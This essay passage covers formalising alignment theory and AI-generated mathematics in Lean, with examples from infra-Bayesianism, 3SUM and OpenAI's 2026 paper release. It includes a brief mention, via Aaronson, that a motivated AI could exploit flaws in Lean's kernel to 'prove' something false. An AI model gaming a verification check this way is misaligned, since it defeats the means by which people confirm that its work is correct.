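Lean, the language two groups are using for Mochizuki's theory, requires every term in a theorem to be defined using terms Lean already has. Most authors start from Mathlib, a public library that builds the real numbers out of fractions, the fractions out of whole numbers, and so on down to Lean's basic rules. A small program, the kernel, then checks every step of the proof. Authors can postpone a step by writing "sorry" in its place, but Lean flags the gap. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Claude took about eleven days to prove the theorem with no such gaps, using only Lean's three standard axioms.

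The central definition of infra-Bayesianism is short enough to serve as an example. The value of a payoff f is the least value of m(f) + b over all the pairs (m, b) in a set B. If there are only finitely many outcomes, Lean needs these lines:

```lean
variable {Ω : Type} [Fintype Ω]

noncomputable def value (B : Set ((Ω → ℝ) × ℝ)) (f : Ω → ℝ) : ℝ :=
  sInf {v | ∃ m b, (m, b) ∈ B ∧ v = (∑ x, m x * f x) + b}
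```

The first line introduces a finite set of outcomes, Ω. In the definition, each pair (m, b) in B consists of a function m, which gives every outcome a weight, and a single number b. The function f gives every outcome a payoff. The last line collects every value of m(f) + b and takes their greatest lower bound, which Mathlib writes as sInf. A reader who has never heard of Murphy or infradistributions can look up every symbol.

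To prove that a bet on heads is worth 0.4 when the coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, the author has to show that no pair in B gives less than 0.4 and that one pair gives exactly 0.4. Once Lean accepts the proof, the theorem is true of these definitions.

The translated definitions may not be the ones the author had in mind. For a set of real numbers, Mathlib's sInf returns the greatest lower bound, but for an empty set it returns 0, where mathematicians usually use infinity. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, an agent with an empty B would therefore value every bet at 0, the worst possible payoff, instead of at infinity. That could matter in infra-Bayesianism, where the Nirvana rule relies on an enormous reward in a case that should never happen. Lean would accept the definition, so someone who knew both the theory and Mathlib would have to notice the problem.

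### Matching the statement to the claim

Mathematicians faced this problem on a large scale in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, but that four days later nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Johan Commelin, who directs the initiative that maintains Mathlib, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that human experts have to read the Lean code to check this. Some of the Lean statements looked weaker to him than the ones in the papers, though he had not confirmed this.

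Checking a translation can take little reading. One of the papers takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the spacing of the prime numbers, has no zeros in a certain region. The Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes another release, where the reader checks twelve statements instead of reading 249 pages.

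A theory in private notation gains less from Lean. The statement about the zeta function is short because Mathlib already contains the function. A theorem about infradistributions would first need a file of new definitions, and the reader would have to check each one for unexpected cases such as the empty set. Lean saves people from reading proofs, but disagreements in alignment theory are mostly about definitions.

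A certificate can also cover less than the papers it accompanies. Freedman's theorem settled the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture for spaces that may crumple, but the smooth version remained open. In December 2026 OpenAI published six papers on the smooth version. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers go further, with a result that infinitely many counterexamples exist.

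Bugs in Lean's kernel have in the past allowed proofs that 0 = 1, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) points out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws to prove something false. But as of November 20, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed. The certified results have a better record than the informal proofs about natural latents.

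### What formalising alignment theory could fix

Alignment theorists were using proof checkers before Lean became popular. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein of MIRI and Ramana Kumar published a method for the older checker HOL4 that lets a user infer a statement from the claim that it is provable. This inference requires a strong extra assumption. They wanted to use the method to verify systems that can replace themselves, a task closely related to the tiling problem.

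The troubles that readers had with more recent theories give some idea of what a Lean version would have changed.

| What happened | Would a Lean version have helped? |
| --- | --- |
| Soares built a counterexample to Wentworth's theorem without knowing one of its conditions | Yes, because a Lean theorem lists every condition |
| Wentworth and Lorell ignored terms that did not become negligible | Yes, because Lean would have required a proof that those terms were small |
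| Wentworth cited the Telephone theorem as a reason to expect small summaries | No, because the theorem is true but sets no limit on their size |
| Readers of infra-Bayesianism didn't know why b was there | No, because the definition includes b without a reason |
| Wentworth's critics doubted that there is one right way to divide the world into variables | No, because Lean accepts any division |

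A proof checker would have saved Gillen and Harwood most of the time they spent on the flaw in the bounty proof, but it would not have shown whether natural latents describe human concepts.

Formalisation could also make it easier to continue a theory after its author leaves. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how people can break a problem into small pieces, solve them one at a time and reassemble them, confident that each is correct. A stranger could therefore prove a missing lemma knowing only its statement and definitions. Somebody would still have to decide which lemmas the theory needs, and Naur thought that kind of judgement was lost with the original team.

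### Checked in a day, then rewritten

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented attempts at ten research-level problems and said that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By autumn, checking had become much faster. On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. The proof was formalized in Lean the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published that month.

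Even with fast checking, people still rework proofs that a machine has verified. One example is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and nobody had lowered the exponent in decades of trying until Claude found an algorithm that did and verified the main results in Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) write in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* that they then worked to understand, simplify, strengthen and extend the algorithm. They were well prepared for this work because they had tried similar approaches without success. Their version takes about n^1.9992 steps.

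They left out algorithms with slightly better exponents, which they had generated with Claude, because these were much more complicated. They also avoided the language of tensors, although it suits much of the algorithm, partly so that people without that background could follow and partly because it often hides the patterns of zeros that their argument depends on. A standard notation can leave out what a new idea needs, much as Newton's dot leaves out the second variable.

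The paper appeared on October 5. Nine days later Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, gave up some of the speed for a simpler argument. It starts from this identity:

(x₁ + p₁)(y₁ + q₁) + (x₂ − p₁)y₁ + (x₁ + p₂)(y₂ + q₂) + (x₂ − p₂)y₂ + x₁(y₃ − q₁ − q₂) + x₂y₃ − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂

Anyone can confirm the identity by multiplying out the brackets, and Lean could do so at once. But the left-hand side uses seven multiplications to calculate something that needs only two, and a correct proof doesn't explain why anyone would want to calculate it that way.

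The x's and y's can be anything, so Karingula and Lovett choose them to make many different results share the first six products, with only the seventh belonging to a single result. Their scheme uses 6/k shared products per result, where they can choose k. With k = 81, each result takes about 1.07 multiplications on average instead of two, if all the results are wanted. Repeating the trick on larger and larger blocks of numbers produces the saving.

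AI models also helped with this simplification. A large group of AI agents explored alternative proofs and possible simplifications, and the two authors developed the argument and its presentation with ChatGPT and Codex. Because the authors directed the work and evaluated the arguments themselves, the case is good evidence that AI can assist a human distiller in a subject with an established vocabulary.

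The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture had a similar history. It implies that quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer look-ups than ordinary computers. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved it using an internal Claude model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) gives two reasons for trusting the proof: it had a Lean certificate, and human experts had reviewed and understood it. Guy Blanc and three colleagues had already written an exposition. Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis in 2009, did not yet understand the proof.

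The certificate did not help people understand what the theorem implied. The theorem rules out one kind of quantum advantage, which Aaronson and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist, and it does not affect Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers. Yet one computer scientist told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead.

### Asking a model instead of the author

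*Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025) proposes "cognitive compilers", tools that translate technical research into more accessible forms. Language models are an obvious candidate, since readers can question them at any hour and as often as they like, even when the author is no longer there to answer.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz used an AI model this way on the night of OpenAI's October release, which included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. She had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written by her husband, quotes messages in which she calls OpenAI's paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. The proof relies on a new code (a way of representing information with redundancy) unlike the codes she knew. She asked Astra, an OpenAI model, how reliably correct codewords pass the proof's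 test and what follows if something other than a correct codeword passes. Astra gave her reasonable answers by combining claims from all over the paper.

An AI model had invented this construction and hardly any human had used it, so it was about as private as a construction can be. But the account comes from one expert and covers one evening. Moshkovitz knew what a reasonable answer would look like. A newcomer, who needs the explanation more, is less able to tell a mistake from a correct answer when both sound equally confident.

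Zhang and colleagues, who studied the history of notations, write that current AI systems rely on established notations and reproduce them. If so, private notation would be the hardest for these systems to translate, which is a reason to expect mistakes. A model trained on many papers about credal sets and very few about infradistributions might give a nearly correct explanation of infradistributions that actually describes credal sets.

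Zhang and colleagues assume this without testing it. Moshkovitz's experience counts somewhat against it, as does Kosoy and Pathak's. GPT 6 Astra used Kosoy and Pathak's notes on robust bandits to improve their main bound, although their published paper uses the ordinary vocabulary of learning theory. In both cases the model had a written account to work from, and nobody compared its performance on private and standard notation.

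Someone could make that comparison by giving a model the infra-Bayesian exercises in the original notation, in standard terms, and in arbitrary symbols with definitions attached, then asking the notation's inventors to mark the answers. If the model did equally well on all three versions, private symbols would be a minor obstacle for it. The test is best run early, before anyone needs the results, because the inventors must still be available to mark the answers.

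Even a very good explainer can only work with the material it receives. A model given the 2020 posts can use the example of COPY and REVERSE HEADS to explain b, because Kosoy and Appel wrote it down. If they had omitted it, the model might produce a plausible reason for b that wasn't theirs. Outsiders' models have almost nothing from MIRI's private programme to explain.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that AI could help while a notation is still new, by flagging ambiguous symbols, warning of clashes with other notations and proposing abbreviations for common patterns. Such a system could have flagged that g and λ each have two meanings in the infra-Bayesian posts before readers had to notice it themselves.

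### More proofs than readers

AI models can also add to the backlog of unexplained work. Within days of the October release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a misplaced minus sign. Leech and colleagues counted 14 others that had needed repairs, and they consider such repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. Readers complained more about the writing. Chaim Goodman-Strauss found new ideas in a paper on tilings but called it "unnecessarily difficult to read". Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, found several papers in his area too vague to amount to proofs, so he could not point to a specific error in them. Daniel Litt suggested treating the papers as something like raw data.

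One topologist told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians now had to choose between checking all of the work and conceding that OpenAI had proved the conjectures. They don't face that choice for papers with Lean certificates, provided the formal statements match those in the papers, but at the time more than half of the papers had no certificate.

Readers could also learn little about how OpenAI had produced the work. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, objected that OpenAI had not disclosed the procedure or the model's architecture. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Those attempts might show which approaches failed and why, which MIRI's account of its private programme also leaves out.

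The most extreme case came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, reading them would take one person about 24 years of full-time work. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

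All mathematicians can share that work, whereas an alignment theory might have three serious readers. If its author used a model to prove a hundred new lemmas in a week, Lean could check them all, but those three readers would still have to decide which ones mattered. Some mathematicians are already trying to shift attention from the number of results to the reasons they are true. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website tracking the problems posed by Paul Erdős, announced in October that he would restructure it for this reason and to stop people using the problems as a scoreboard.
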